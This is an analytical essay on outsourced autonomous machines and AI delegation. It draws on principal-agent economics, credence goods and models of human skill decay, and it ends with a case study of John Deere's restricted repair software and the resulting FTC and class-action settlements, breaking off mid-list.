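# Outsourced autonomy and the owner's ability to judge it

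## What an owner needs in order to judge a hired agent

With autonomy as a service, a vendor keeps a self-directing machine or program running and updated, and the customer pays for its work by subscription, by use or by result. A farmer can buy spraying this way, and a company can buy customer support. The vendor usually handles repairs too, so the owner of the farm or company neither operates the machine nor opens it up, and may not be able to tell good work from bad. Economists studied much of this problem long before driverless machines, mostly by thinking about doctors, mechanics and tenant farmers.

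A hypothetical farmer drove and repaired one tractor for twenty years and now pays a vendor by the acre for driverless planting and spraying. While driving, the farmer noticed where the engine laboured in packed soil, where the wheels slipped and which corner had weeds. While repairing it, the farmer learned which bearings wore out first, how long a repair took and what the part cost. Hardly any of this learning took deliberate effort, because it came with the work. Now the farmer gets an invoice, a map of the acres covered and, months later, a crop. The new arrangement may well be better, but it is hard for the farmer to find out whether it is.

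### Hidden action and hidden information

Economists call the person who wants work done the principal and whoever does it the agent. Here the farmer is the principal, and the agent is the driverless machine together with the vendor that controls it. *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) divides the problems between principal and agent into hidden action and hidden information. With hidden action, the principal cannot see what the agent does and cannot work it out from the result, because luck also affects the result. A thin crop may come from careless planting or from a dry May. With hidden information, the agent has observed something that the principal has not. The farmer may watch the sprayer go out and still not know whether there were enough weeds to justify the trip.

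The usual remedy for hidden action is to tie pay to results. In Arrow's model, the agent chooses an action *a*, which shifts the odds of an outcome *x*. The principal pays the agent a fee *s(x)* under a rule set in advance and keeps *x* − *s(x)*. The agent picks the action that maximizes the expected value of *V(s(x))* − *W(a)*, where *V* is the value the agent puts on the money and *W(a)* is the burden of the effort.

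A vendor paid by the acre earns the same for an acre planted badly as for one planted well, at least until the farmer finds out and leaves. At the other extreme, the vendor could keep the whole crop and pay the farmer a fixed sum. Arrow noted that the hidden action would then no longer matter, provided the agent did not mind risk, but for the farmer this amounts to renting out the land. Agents who do mind risk want to share it, and sharecropping is an old way to do that.

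Monitoring is the other standard remedy, and repeated dealings make it easier. Arrow described a scheme in which the principal keeps a running total of outcomes and penalises the agent if the total falls below a set level. If the level is well chosen, the scheme will rarely penalise an agent who does the agreed work but is certain to eventually penalise one who keeps shirking.

A farmer who judges planting by the harvest may need years to tell poor work from bad luck. Suppose that poor planting lowers yield by 3 bushels an acre, while luck varies each field's yield with a standard deviation of 10 bushels an acre. Averaging over *n* harvests reduces that standard deviation to 10/√*n*, so the shortfall is twice as large as the noise only after about 45 field-harvests, or nine fields for five years. This assumes that luck affects each field independently, but weather affects many fields at once.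 Comparison with the neighbours' fields in the same year would remove some of the effect of shared weather; Arrow made the same point about principals with several agents who face the same uncertainty. Even then, the farmer has to know what yield good planting would have produced.

### Search, experience and credence goods

Some kinds of quality are much easier to judge than others. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson separated search goods, which a buyer can inspect before paying, from experience goods, whose quality a buyer learns only by using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. A vendor's brochure can describe search qualities directly, as Nelson argued in *Advertising as Information*. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added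 credence goods, for which the buyer cannot judge the quality, or whether the good was needed, even after using it.

One purchase can have all three kinds of quality. The farmer can compare prices per acre before signing, will see in June whether the rows came up, and may never learn whether the second spraying was necessary.

Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, attribute fraud in these markets to two conditions. The customer lacks the expertise to know what the job requires, and it is cheaper for one supplier to do both the diagnosis and the repair. A driverless sprayer that also decides where to spray meets the second condition by design. If the vendor charges for each acre sprayed, it earns more when its own system finds more weeds.

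A car repair shows what can go wrong. Suppose that a car breaks down and the motor only needs an adjustment. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish three failures:

- Overtreatment: the garage replaces the whole engine, and the customer, whose car runs again, cannot tell the difference.
- Undertreatment: the car needs a major repair and gets a minor one, so the fault remains.
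- Overcharging: the garage makes the adjustment and bills for an engine.

A dishonest garage chooses among these frauds according to what the customer can check. If the customer pays only when the car works, the garage gains nothing from undertreatment. It will then overcharge, because it can bill for an unnecessary engine without the expense of fitting one. If the customer also asks to take the old parts home, false billing gets harder, and overtreatment becomes the profitable fraud whenever the expensive repair carries the higher margin. A customer who can tell that the old part was sound can detect overtreatment too. Dulleck and Kerschbamer observe that a customer able to make the diagnosis may have no credence problem at all.

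This is roughly what the farmer's workshop used to provide. The evidence is mixed on whether sellers treat knowledgeable buyers better. Chiu and Karni cite a field experiment in which Athens taxi drivers took significantly longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the route. But a trade article, *Why Customers Who 'Already Know What's Wrong' Pay More*, describes a field experiment on repairs in which customers who arrived with a correct diagnosis paid no less than others, and those with a wrong one paid more than double. If that holds generally, an owner with half-remembered skill could do worse than an owner with none, at least when they tell the seller what they think is wrong.

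### The five requirements

To evaluate a hired agent, an owner must be able to tell how well the agent's work serves the owner's interests. This ability has five requirements.

1. A standard of good work. For maize this might be seed two inches down, with few gaps in the row. Without some such figure the farmer has nothing to compare the field with.
2. Records of what the agent did. A log of position, speed and seed depth would show whether the machine skipped a wet corner.
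3. Access for testing. A farmer who may dig up seed, or have the vendor leave one strip unsprayed, does not have to take the log on trust.
4. Skill to interpret the results. Patchy rows can come from worn planter parts, cold soil or birds, and someone has to tell these apart.
5. A means to act on them. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, study buyers who cannot go to court and rely solely on the threat to end the business relationship. The threat is a weak one if the planting season will be over before another vendor can come.

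Some tasks are harder and more expensive to check than others. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) applies the principal-agent problem to AI agents and uses "verifiability" for how hard and expensive it is to check an outcome. A computer can check a formal proof, so the principal need not trust whoever wrote it. Open-ended research requires either a trusted agent or a lot of expensive human oversight. Planting depth is closer to the proof, because the owner can check it with a spade. The need for spraying is harder to verify, because spraying kills the weeds that would have shown whether it was worthwhile, which is why the unsprayed strip is useful.

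Having only some of the five may not be enough. Dulleck and colleagues ran an experiment with 936 participants in which only the seller learned whether the buyer needed the cheap or the expensive version of a good. In some conditions the seller had to supply a version that was good enough (liability), and in others the seller had to bill for the version actually supplied (verifiability, in a narrower sense than the one used for AI agents). Liability made a large difference and verifiability a small one at best, although standard theory predicts that either rule would make the market efficient. Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds also had little effect, and competition lowered prices without raising efficiency when sellers had no liability.

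The billing rule gave buyers something like an honest record, but they still could not know what the job had required. A farmer who gets access only to the vendor's logs may be in a similar position. Unlike the buyers in the experiment, though, the farmer can investigate what is needed by walking the field.

### Never able, shut out, or out of practice

An owner may be unable to judge a vendor's work for three reasons. The owner may never have had the ability. The owner may have lost access, meaning they could judge the work but the vendor withholds the data, tools or permission they need. Or the owner may have lost the skill, meaning they have the data and tools but can no longer interpret them because they lack practice or trained staff.

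An owner who can't judge an agent's work may lack access, may have lost the skill, or may never have had it. The complaint "we can't tell what it's doing" fits all three. One way to separate them is to give the owner the missing data, tools and permission. If the owner can then judge the work, the problem was access. If the owner still can't, but could once judge comparable work with comparable information, the owner has lost skill. Otherwise, the owner never had the ability. A new contract or a repair law can restore access, but it will do little for a firm that has lost skill, such as one whose last mechanic retired five years ago.

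The test is harder to apply when the machine has also changed. A farmer who could once hear a failing bearing may never have been able to judge software that picks out weeds in camera images, so failing to judge it now is not evidence of forgetting. Before-and-after comparisons must therefore use the same kind of fault. The explanations can also become harder to separate over time, because an owner without data has nothing to practise on and may lose the skill. Formal models of skill decay are meant to describe this process.

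### The strong claim and the weak claim

The claim that outsourcing weakens judgement has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, an owner who stops operating a machine can no longer judge its work, even with full access to data and tools. In the weak version, the owner can still judge the work but must give up more to do so, perhaps by hiring an inspector, paying for logs or setting aside part of a field for test strips.

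The strong claim would be weaker if owners who stopped operating years ago still caught faults reliably once they had the records, or if people who had never operated the machine judged it about as well as those who do. It would be stronger if owners who stopped operating but kept full access became worse at judging the machine than similar owners who kept operating it. Cases in which a vendor locked the owner out cannot settle the matter, because they don't show what the owner could have done with access.

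The weak claim is harder to refute. An owner who drove the tractor could observe the work without extra effort, and it would be surprising if losing that evidence made judging no harder. But a driverless machine may record far more than a driver notices, and if the vendor hands over the records, judging could become easier than before. The test is to compare the cost of catching a fault of a given size before and after the switch. If that cost stays level or falls, the weak claim is wrong for that case.

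### Surgeons and airlines

People choose surgeons and airlines, and sometimes reject them for good reasons, without having operated on anyone or flown a plane. This is an objection to the view that judgement requires practice.

*Experts*, by the philosopher Goldman (2001), examines how a novice can reasonably prefer one expert to another. It lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals and credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records. Goldman thought track records may be the best of these, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only an expert can assess today. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse for a given date in 2130, but anyone in the street that day will see whether it happens. A novice who could not have said what was wrong with an air conditioner can also see that it works again after the repair. Airline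 passengers benefit from track records too, since everyone can see arrivals and crashes, and other people count them.

The remaining kinds of evidence need more care. To illustrate bias, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A vendor's report on its own machines deserves similar caution. Goldman also shows that a second expert's agreement adds weight only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Dealers who just repeat the diagnosis on the vendor's screen don't meet this condition, so their agreement adds no weight, however many of them there are.

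Patients can often see whether an operation worked, but whether they needed it is a credence quality, which they may be unable to judge even afterwards. Chiu and Karni cite a finding from the Swiss canton of Ticino that the general population had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives. We would expect such a gap if lay patients were poor judges of need, but doctors may also be healthier or more wary of surgery, so overtreatment may not explain all of it. Arrow pointed out that doctors' fees do not depend on results. In his account, professional ethics largely holds doctors to their duty, backed by reputation and to some extent by formal punishment. Malpractice law adds less, because it does not cover ordinary shirking and requires an unusual kind of evidence.

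Lay judgement relies on visible results and on other people who can check the work, and it fails where both are missing. Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* uses the term "cognitive islands" for fields in which only an expert can evaluate another expert, because outsiders can't test the expertise themselves and the field has no link to another field where they can. Planting is plainly not a cognitive island, but some of the decisions inside a vendor's software may be, at least for a farmer acting alone. Test laboratories and retained experts could supply the missing link. A track record is also useful only if it belongs to the agent now doing the work, which is a safer assumption about a surgeon than about a machine that the vendor updates every few weeks.

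For work with visible results, then, the objection is a serious problem for the strong claim but a much smaller one for the weak claim. Licensing boards, accident investigators and malpractice courts are expensive, and passengers and patients can judge the work they hire at little cost because everyone shares the expense. A farmer with an unusual machine and a single vendor may have to pay the full cost of checking.

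## Models of how delegation can weaken supervision

A farmer who has stopped driving may get a little worse each year at noticing poor planting, but the vendor's work need not get worse at the same pace. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the vendor gains 6 on a job by cutting corners, such as by running the planter too fast, and loses 10 if the farmer finds out. If the farmer finds out with probability *q*, cutting corners is worth 6 − 10*q* to the vendor. This is negative as long as *q* stays above 0.6, so the vendor works carefully.

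At first the farmer would catch 80% of bad jobs. This rate falls by two percentage points a season until it reaches 50%. The vendor does no bad jobs in the first ten seasons, so the farmer gets no warning. In the eleventh, the rate is 58%, cutting corners is worth 0.2 to the vendor, and the vendor starts doing it on every job. The farmer now misses 42% of the bad jobs.

The jump comes from the vendor's calculation. If bad jobs were honest mistakes that happened at a steady rate, the share that the farmer missed would rise gradually from 20% to 50%. The example also assumes that the vendor knows roughly how often the farmer catches bad work. A vendor with thousands of customers probably knows the average from complaints and may run the same software for all of them. It would then have little reason to respond to one farmer's loss of skill, but it could respond strongly to a decline across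 its whole customer base. A larger penalty would help. If the vendor lost 20 instead of 10, careful work would remain the more profitable choice until the detection rate fell to 30%.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The idea that automation weakens the skill needed to supervise it goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft. An experienced plant operator can move the output to a new level with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. This skill deteriorates without use, so after years of watching an automatic system, an expert may have become a beginner again. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

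Knowledge of the process is also easy to retrieve only if people use it often. According to Bainbridge, it develops only through use and feedback, so classroom teaching can't replace practice. Former manual operators were supervising the automated plants of the time, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants relied on skills that later operators would not have.

Bainbridge also worried about monitoring. Research on vigilance had found that even motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display on which little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, no operator can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable, which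 Bainbridge called an "impossible task", since the company may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

A freshly trained operator couldn't do it either, so the ability was missing from the start rather than lost. It is also less of a problem for most owners than for plant operators, who may have only seconds to catch an error. The farmer can dig up seed a week later to check the planting.

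Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because operators rarely have to step in. Bainbridge suggested giving them a short period of manual control in each shift or, if that sounded laughable, practice on a simulator.

### Reliable machines and scarce practice

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, put this irony into an equation. In their model, a firm has an AI system that does a job better than its worker but fails with probability π, and then the worker must do the job alone. The firm chooses a level of engagement *h* between 0 and 1, meaning how much of the work still goes through the worker. Engagement lowers output today, since the worker is worse at the job than the AI, but it affects how skilled the worker will be in the next period. The worker's skill changes by

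(1 − π) × [*h*(φπ + γ) − γ] × (the AI's level − the worker's level),

where φ is the speed of learning and γ the speed of erosion. Skill holds steady when the bracket is zero, which happens at *h* = γ/(φπ + γ).

The share of work that the firm must route through the worker to preserve skill rises as AI failures become rarer. With φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3, values from the paper's illustrations, that share is 60% when the AI fails 40% of the time, 86% when it fails 10% of the time, and 98% when it fails 1% of the time.

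Workers' extra skill earns the firm money later only if the AI fails, so the value of that skill falls as π falls. A firm whose workers can't leave therefore engages them less, or at least no more, when it expects fewer failures. How well the AI performs when it works doesn't affect this decision.

When workers can leave, some firms may try to attract them by keeping them in practice, while others let a rival do the training. In one numerical example, the firm that did no training earned 7.73 per worker and the firm that did it earned 7.47, because the trained workers were free to move. A farmer who pays to keep a mechanic in practice similarly risks losing the mechanic to another employer.

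The model's weakest assumption is probably that workers learn most from an AI that works fairly often and fails fairly often, because they need both good output to study and failures to practise on. Singh and colleagues chose this form for simplicity and tried others. If workers instead learn from exposure to a working system, the engagement needed to preserve skill is γ/(φ + γ), or about 38% with the numbers above, however reliable the system becomes, and the irony disappears. An owner who reads detailed logs might learn this way.

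The model fits owners badly in two other ways. It assumes that a worker who is at least as good as the AI loses no skill from disuse, but such experts were the ones Bainbridge worried about. It also assumes that failures are obvious, so the worker substitutes for the AI and never has to judge whether it has failed.

### When reliance follows results

The firm in that model plans ahead. Many people just use whatever has been working, and Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, examine where this leads. Their model has a person with skill θ, who hands a share *p* of tasks to an AI with skill θₐ. All three run from 0 to 1. The person's expected loss on a task is (1 − θ)², and the AI's is (1 − θₐ)². Skill and reliance then change together:

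dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − *p*)(1 − θ) − Δ*p*θ]

d*p*/dt = κ*p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

In the first equation, tasks the person does alone build skill and delegated tasks let it decay, at a rate set by Δ. In the second, the person delegates more whenever the AI does better work, and κ sets how quickly. The factors in front of the brackets keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

If the person always delegates the same share *p* of the work, the ordinary loss of skill from disuse is limited, and skill settles at a single level, (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p* + Δ*p*). With Δ = 2, someone who always delegates a fifth of the work ends up with a skill of two thirds, and someone who always delegates half ends up with one third.

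When people adjust how much they delegate according to results, there are two stable outcomes: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with full delegation. A boundary separates the starting points that lead to each. Suppose the AI's skill is 0.5 and two people also start at 0.5. For them, the boundary is at delegating one third of the work. The person who starts by delegating 30% gets enough practice to overtake the AI, then delegates less and less, and ends with full skill. The person who starts by delegating 36% falls slightly behind the AI, delegates more as a result, and ends with no skill.

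Better AI lowers the boundary. If the AI's skill were 0.8, the boundary for someone with a skill of 0.8 would be at 11%, and no higher for anyone less skilled. The person who was safe at 30% would now lose the skill too. Huang and Vishnoi also prove that anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI will eventually perform worse than if they had never had it, even if it helped at first.

That last result depends heavily on the model's assumption that a person who keeps practising without AI eventually becomes perfect, and so always ends up better than the AI. If the person's skill could reach at most 0.7 and the AI's were 0.9, full delegation would produce better work indefinitely, though the person would still lose the skill.

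The model also includes an evaluator, such as a teacher or a benchmark, that grades every task. That assumption is reasonable for students, but it removes the owner's problem with a credence good. Huang and Vishnoi do consider people who misjudge the AI, and find that those who overrate it are more likely to end up without skill, while those who underrate it are less likely to.

### Small differences in checking ability

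Doing a job and checking it are different skills, and Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, give them separate variables. A worker has checking ability α and efficiency β at doing the job by hand. The worker chooses *d*, the probability of handing the job to the AI, and *s*, the effort to put into checking the result. If the worker alone succeeds with probability *W*, the AI succeeds with probability *A*, and a check catches an AI error with probability *C*, the job turns out right with probability

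(1 − *d*)*W* + *dA* + *d*(1 − *A*)*CW*.

The last term covers errors that the worker catches and then fixes. *C* rises with both α and *s*, but each extra bit of effort adds less than the one before. The worker weighs the chance of success against the effort of doing, checking and redoing the work.

For any given checking effort, the worker's net benefit is linear in *d*, so the worker does best by delegating either everything or nothing, and a tiny difference in ability can change which is better. In the paper's default settings, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A worker with β = 0.75 switches at an α of about 0.25. Just below that value, the worker does everything by hand and gets 75% right. Just above it, the worker delegates everything, catches about 22% of the AI's errors, and gets 71% right. The slightly better checker therefore delivers worse work, but prefers to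 delegate because it takes roughly half the effort.

The paper also fits its variables to data from one clinician reading chest X-rays in 38 cases. The clinician matched the expert panel on all 14 possible findings in 44.7% of cases when working alone and in 39.5% with AI, while the AI alone did so in 36.8%. With AI, the clinician's time per case fell by about a third. The fit implies that the clinician caught roughly 9% of the AI's errors. Huang and colleagues present the fit as a way to connect the model to data, not as a test of the model, and data from one clinician would provide only a weak test.

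The abrupt switch depends on the assumption of a straight-line relationship. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that grows with the square of *d*, some workers delegate only part of the work and the change becomes smoother. Excessive delegation still occurs, so it seems the more robust of the two results.

The model describes a single decision with fixed ability α, and combining it with fading skill does not support the conclusion that owners will suddenly stop checking. If α drifts below 0.25 in the example above, the worker takes the job back and does it by hand, which a farmer who has sold the tractor can't do. For someone who finds the manual work much more burdensome (β = 0.5), checking effort falls from 0.49 at α = 0.3 to 0.15 at α = 0.2 and reaches zero near α = 0.18, so oversight fades without a jump. The sudden change in the planting illustration required a vendor who reacts to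 being checked less, whereas here the AI's quality stays the same whatever the worker does.

The harm in this model also comes from a conflict of interest between worker and employer. If both want the same thing, access to AI never makes the employer worse off. A farmer who personally checks the vendor's work is in effect both worker and employer, so the harm applies mainly to companies whose employees do the checking.

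### Who trains the next checkers

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply the problem to a whole economy. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. The core of the model is two costs for each task:

- Cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ computing power
- Cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ expert's experience

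In a model by Catalini and colleagues, firms automate a task when doing so costs less than a human wage, and they can afford to verify the work when that costs less than their budget for checking. The cost to automate keeps falling because computing power grows quickly. The cost to verify depends on people and on how long mistakes take to show, which ranges from milliseconds for a programming error to years for a business investment. Some tasks therefore become cheap to automate but remain too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to automate many of them anyway, because the firm keeps the savings while others bear part of the risk. When firms use AI to check AI, the model adds a penalty for mistakes that both systems share.

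Experience is the part that can shrink. Junior staff traditionally learned by doing routine work next to experts, where they could see which details the experts paid attention to and which they ignored. Routine work is often the cheapest to automate, so each firm saves money by giving it to AI, and years later there are fewer people who can check what the AI does. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". In the simple version of their model, experience grows with hours of practice and decays at a constant rate, so in the long run it equals

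(hours of real practice + hours of simulated practice) ÷ rate of forgetting.

If real practice halves and nothing replaces it, experience eventually halves, and at the same wage the cost of verifying each task doubles. If a check that used to cost $600 now costs $1,200, a firm willing to pay up to $1,000 stops checking. A fuller version of the model multiplies formal education by practice, so no amount of schooling makes up for having no practice, which is close to Bainbridge's point about classrooms. Simulators could replace the lost practice, but someone would have to pay for hours that workers used to get as part of the job.

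Catalini and colleagues assume, rather than derive, that people practise less as AI can do more. This seems fair for many routine jobs, though automation may also create new hands-on work. It is more questionable that time spent checking adds nothing to experience in their model. A mechanic who spent all day inspecting repairs made by a machine would learn nothing from it. If checking is good practice, the loss of junior work matters less, provided that firms let juniors do some of the checking.

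### What the cases could test

These models mostly describe workers, learners or employers, and Catalini and colleagues model entire economies. None of the equations above includes a vendor who can withhold logs, lock the diagnostic tools or change the software overnight. An owner can lose access to logs and tools on the day of purchase without losing any skill. The Catalini model might represent this lost access as a longer wait before the outcome is known, and it would represent an owner's lack of practice as lower experience. Both raise the cost of checking, so the cost alone isn't enough to tell which has happened.

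The models also say little about whether judgement fades along with the ability to do the work. In Huang and Vishnoi and Singh and colleagues, the skill that fades is skill at doing the job. Catalini and colleagues take it for granted that people learn to check by doing. Whether that is true is a question for experiments. Still, several predictions carry over to owners, and the cases could count for or against them:

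- The longer ago an owner stopped operating, the worse their judgement should be, as the strong claim also implies. Huang and Vishnoi accept that their model would be in trouble if early reliance had no effect on later skill among people who started out equally skilled.
- Owners of very reliable machines should be worse at diagnosing a given fault than owners whose machines often break down. If they do equally well, perhaps because they study the logs, the irony in Singh and colleagues' model does not extend to owners.
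- Checks with slow results should disappear first. A farmer would stop checking for soil damage that takes years to show before giving up on counting seedlings.
- Firms that automate entry-level work should run short of new inspectors even while their senior staff can still do the job. A firm that trains capable inspectors without giving them any hands-on work would be evidence against the Missing Junior Loop.
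- If vendors respond to weaker checking, their work should stay good for a long time and then get worse quickly. A steady rise in faults would fit honest error better. A sudden drop in quality would not be enough to confirm the prediction, since a bad software update could look the same.

Disputes over locked repair software can test little of this if the mechanics involved still fix machines every day, because their skills have had no chance to fade.

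## John Deere's repair software and who could diagnose a tractor

A mechanic who has repaired tractors for thirty years may be unable to finish repairing a new one because the last steps require the manufacturer's software. American farmers brought a class action over this problem against John Deere, the largest maker of farm equipment in the United States. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, also sued the company, together with five states. In 2026 Deere agreed to settle both cases, so no court has ruled on whether the accusations are true. Much of the public detail about the software comes from the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2025), whose allegations Deere has neither admitted nor denied.

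### How a technician diagnoses a tractor

In the late 1980s Deere began fitting its large tractors and combine harvesters with electronic control units (ECUs), small computers that monitor and control particular functions of the machine. A large tractor can have 20 or more ECUs.

Suppose a combine loses power halfway through the harvest. One of its electronic control units (ECUs) has registered a reading outside the normal range and stored a diagnostic trouble code. The code identifies the abnormal reading but not always its cause. Low fuel pressure, for example, could result from a worn pump, a blocked filter or a faulty sensor. A technician connects a computer to the combine, reads the code, checks other readings and runs tests. If the technician commands a valve to open and the pressure doesn't change, the valve may be faulty.

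After fitting a new part, the technician may have to calibrate the ECU so that it interprets the part's signals correctly. For a new ECU, and for some sensors and valves, the technician must also download software called "payload files" from a Deere server and install it on the machine, a process called "reprogramming". The Repair Association's *High Availability Farming*, written by campaigners for repair rights, explained that Deere created this software for each serial number and that only dealers could install it. A farmer who had fitted the right part correctly could therefore still have to wait for a dealer to activate it.

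Technicians at Deere's dealers do this work with Service ADVISOR, a program Deere developed around 1999. It also gives them a database of known problems and solutions, and a helpdesk where Deere's engineers try to solve new ones. Reprogramming is routine. The FTC counted 1.8 million instances on Deere farm machines worldwide in the year to June 2023.

### The dealers' tool and the customers' tool

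Deere released a limited version, Customer Service ADVISOR, for farm machines in 2017. At first, owners could get it only through dealers, who did little to promote it. Deere began selling it on its own website in 2022. According to the FTC, the two versions differed as follows:

| | Dealers' Service ADVISOR | Customer Service ADVISOR |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic information | Full | Limited |
| Tests and calibrations | All | Some |
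| Installing payload files | Yes | No |
| Database of known solutions | Yes | No |
| Helpdesk with Deere's engineers | Yes | No |
| Price | Monthly fee for each dealer location | $3,160 for the first year, then $2,560 a year |

An owner with the customer version might find a fault and still be unable to fix it. Other companies, including Bosch, sold tools that worked with Deere machines, but these could not read and clear every code or reprogram an ECU. The FTC quoted a Deere employee who expected the price of the customer version to put off nearly all customers, "but then we can't be accused of not making it available". In the employee's experience, selling the tool reduced complaints without hurting the dealers' repair business.

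The FTC argued that Deere wanted to keep repairs at its dealers in order to sell parts. Dealers fitted Deere's own parts almost exclusively, while owners and independent mechanics often bought cheaper ones. Deere internally called part of its strategy "Control the Wrench".

### What a trouble code did not reveal

Owners often could not tell whether a fault needed a dealer. An examination of fault codes across 14 equipment families found 2,958 that only a dealer could resolve. Only 185 of these codes (6%) came with a message to contact a dealer. An owner might therefore start a repair, or pay an independent mechanic to start it, and only then discover that it needed the dealers' software. Other owners took machines to a dealer for repairs they could have done themselves.

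How much an owner could infer from a missing message depends on how many codes owners could resolve on their own. The FTC did not report that number, and it can't be worked out from the 6% figure. Assuming every code came up equally often, an owner who saw no message could have fixed the fault about nine times in ten if there were 30,000 such codes, but only about one time in four if there were 1,000.

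A company witness said Deere itself had no reference guide to which codes a customer could resolve without a dealer. The witness said that making one would take a team from several departments, including sixteen hours of work by specialist engineers for each model. Even if the whole job took ten times as long, it would be a small expense for a company whose large machines sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars each.

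Owners did not know which repairs needed a dealer, and they could not have learned it from experience with machinery, because it depended on which functions Deere had left out of the customers' software. Deere could have compiled this information but had not.

The FTC alleged that buyers could not work out the lifetime cost of a tractor or combine, because they could not predict how often it would break down or how many of the repairs would need a dealer. If one combine cost $20,000 less than another but needed fifteen more hours of dealer labour a year, the extra labour would cost about $42,000 over 17 years, Deere's estimate of a combine's average life. That assumes a rate of $165 an hour, the midpoint of the $130 to $200 that dealers generally charged in 2024. A buyer who knew about the extra labour would probably choose the other machine, but if buyers don't know, a rival manufacturer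 gains little by making its machines cheaper to repair.

No one can fully know a tractor's lifetime cost in advance, since it depends partly on future weather and field conditions. But a manufacturer that sees thousands of machines can estimate the average much better than a farmer who has owned three. The FTC alleged that Deere had some information on lifetime costs and did not consistently share it with customers. Most individual farmers probably could never judge this cost themselves, even when tractors were mechanical.

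### Safety, emissions and intellectual property

Deere defended its restrictions partly on safety grounds. Modern Farmer's *John Deere to Sell Diagnostic Software Directly to Farmers* (2022) reported the company's argument that machines with hundreds of sensors could be dangerous if programmed incorrectly. Its chief technology officer, Jahmy Hindman, worried that users could accidentally lose control of a machine after changing its software. Deere also objected on environmental grounds, citing the Clean Air Act, and raised concerns about its intellectual property.

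The FTC called these concerns a pretext. Its complaint cited Environmental Protection Agency guidance that owners and independent shops should get any emissions repair tools that dealers have. According to the FTC, Deere employees acknowledged this guidance while the company used the environmental argument against state repair bills. One dealer called environmental compliance "the magic bullet" for defeating such bills. The FTC added that Deere already supported repair by owners in other parts of the world, and that makers of cars and diesel trucks did so in the United States.

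The quotations are evidence about motive, but a company can use a safety argument cynically and still be right about the danger. The comparison with trucks is more useful, because trucks also have emissions controls and can kill people when they go wrong. Hindman was also worried about people changing the software, which the dealers' tool does not let them do. A dealer's technician installs the payload file as Deere supplies it, and cannot modify it or read the source code, the instructions that programmers write. An owner with the same tool could not rewrite the software either, which also weakens the objection about intellectual property. Some risk remains, because an untrained owner could still calibrate a machine badly.

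Deere later released much of what it had withheld. In August 2025, seven months after the FTC sued, it launched Operations Center PRO Service, a tool that let owners reprogram ECUs. John Deere's *You Can Fix Your Deere* (2025) presented the tool as a response to customers who wanted more control. The launch is hard to reconcile with the view that reprogramming by owners is too dangerous to allow.

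### The class settlement

Deere had already made promises about repair, through its trade association's 2018 statement of principles and a memorandum it signed with the American Farm Bureau Federation in 2023. According to the FTC, Deere believed the memorandum required it to provide only the limited customer tool. 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* reported that such memorandums had few or no enforcement mechanisms, so farmers could do little when the tools fell short.

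In April 2026 Deere agreed to settle the farmers' class action by paying $99 million into a fund for people who had paid its dealers for repairs since January 2018, and by providing digital repair tools for ten years. Judge Iain Johnston, who oversees both cases, gave the deal preliminary approval on 18 May, according to Paul, Weiss' *FTC Settles Right to Repair Monopolization Case Against Deere*.

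*John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a news report that cited a court document and put the payment at 26% to 53% of what farmers had been overcharged. If these percentages refer to the whole fund, the estimated overcharge was between about $187 million and $381 million. Farmers will not receive the whole fund, because lawyers' fees and litigation expenses could take up to $51 million, according to *John Deere Settlement* (2026), a critical guide from the advocacy group Farm Action. That could leave $48 million, before administrative costs, for more than 200,000 class members, or at most $240 each on average if all of them claimed. Payments depend on hours of dealer labour, and the formula leaves out the price of parts.

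The payments also depend on the accuracy of repair records. *Farmer Seeks Delay in John Deere Settlement Deadlines* (Martin, 2026) describes an emergency request by Jared Wilson, a Missouri farmer who alleged that records from 13 farms were missing invoices, contained duplicates and assigned repairs to farmers who had already sold the machine. The judge denied the challenge, according to DTN Progressive Farmer's *Judge Denies Farm Challenge to $99M John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (2026). Farmers who did not keep their own invoices may struggle to notice such errors.

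### The FTC order

After the class settlement, Judge Johnston asked whether it had left the FTC's lawsuit without a purpose, as Koenig (2026), in *'What're We Doing Here?' Judge Asks FTC After Deere Deal*, reported. The FTC continued, and on 8 July 2026 it filed an agreed order with Deere and the five states. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) would require Deere to offer owners and independent mechanics repair resources equivalent to those of its dealers. It lists 27 of them, which include:

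- reading and clearing trouble codes, and viewing live and stored readings;
- running tests to confirm a diagnosis or check that a repair worked;
- calibrating the machine, replacing ECUs and engines, and installing payload files;
- searching manuals and the database of known solutions;
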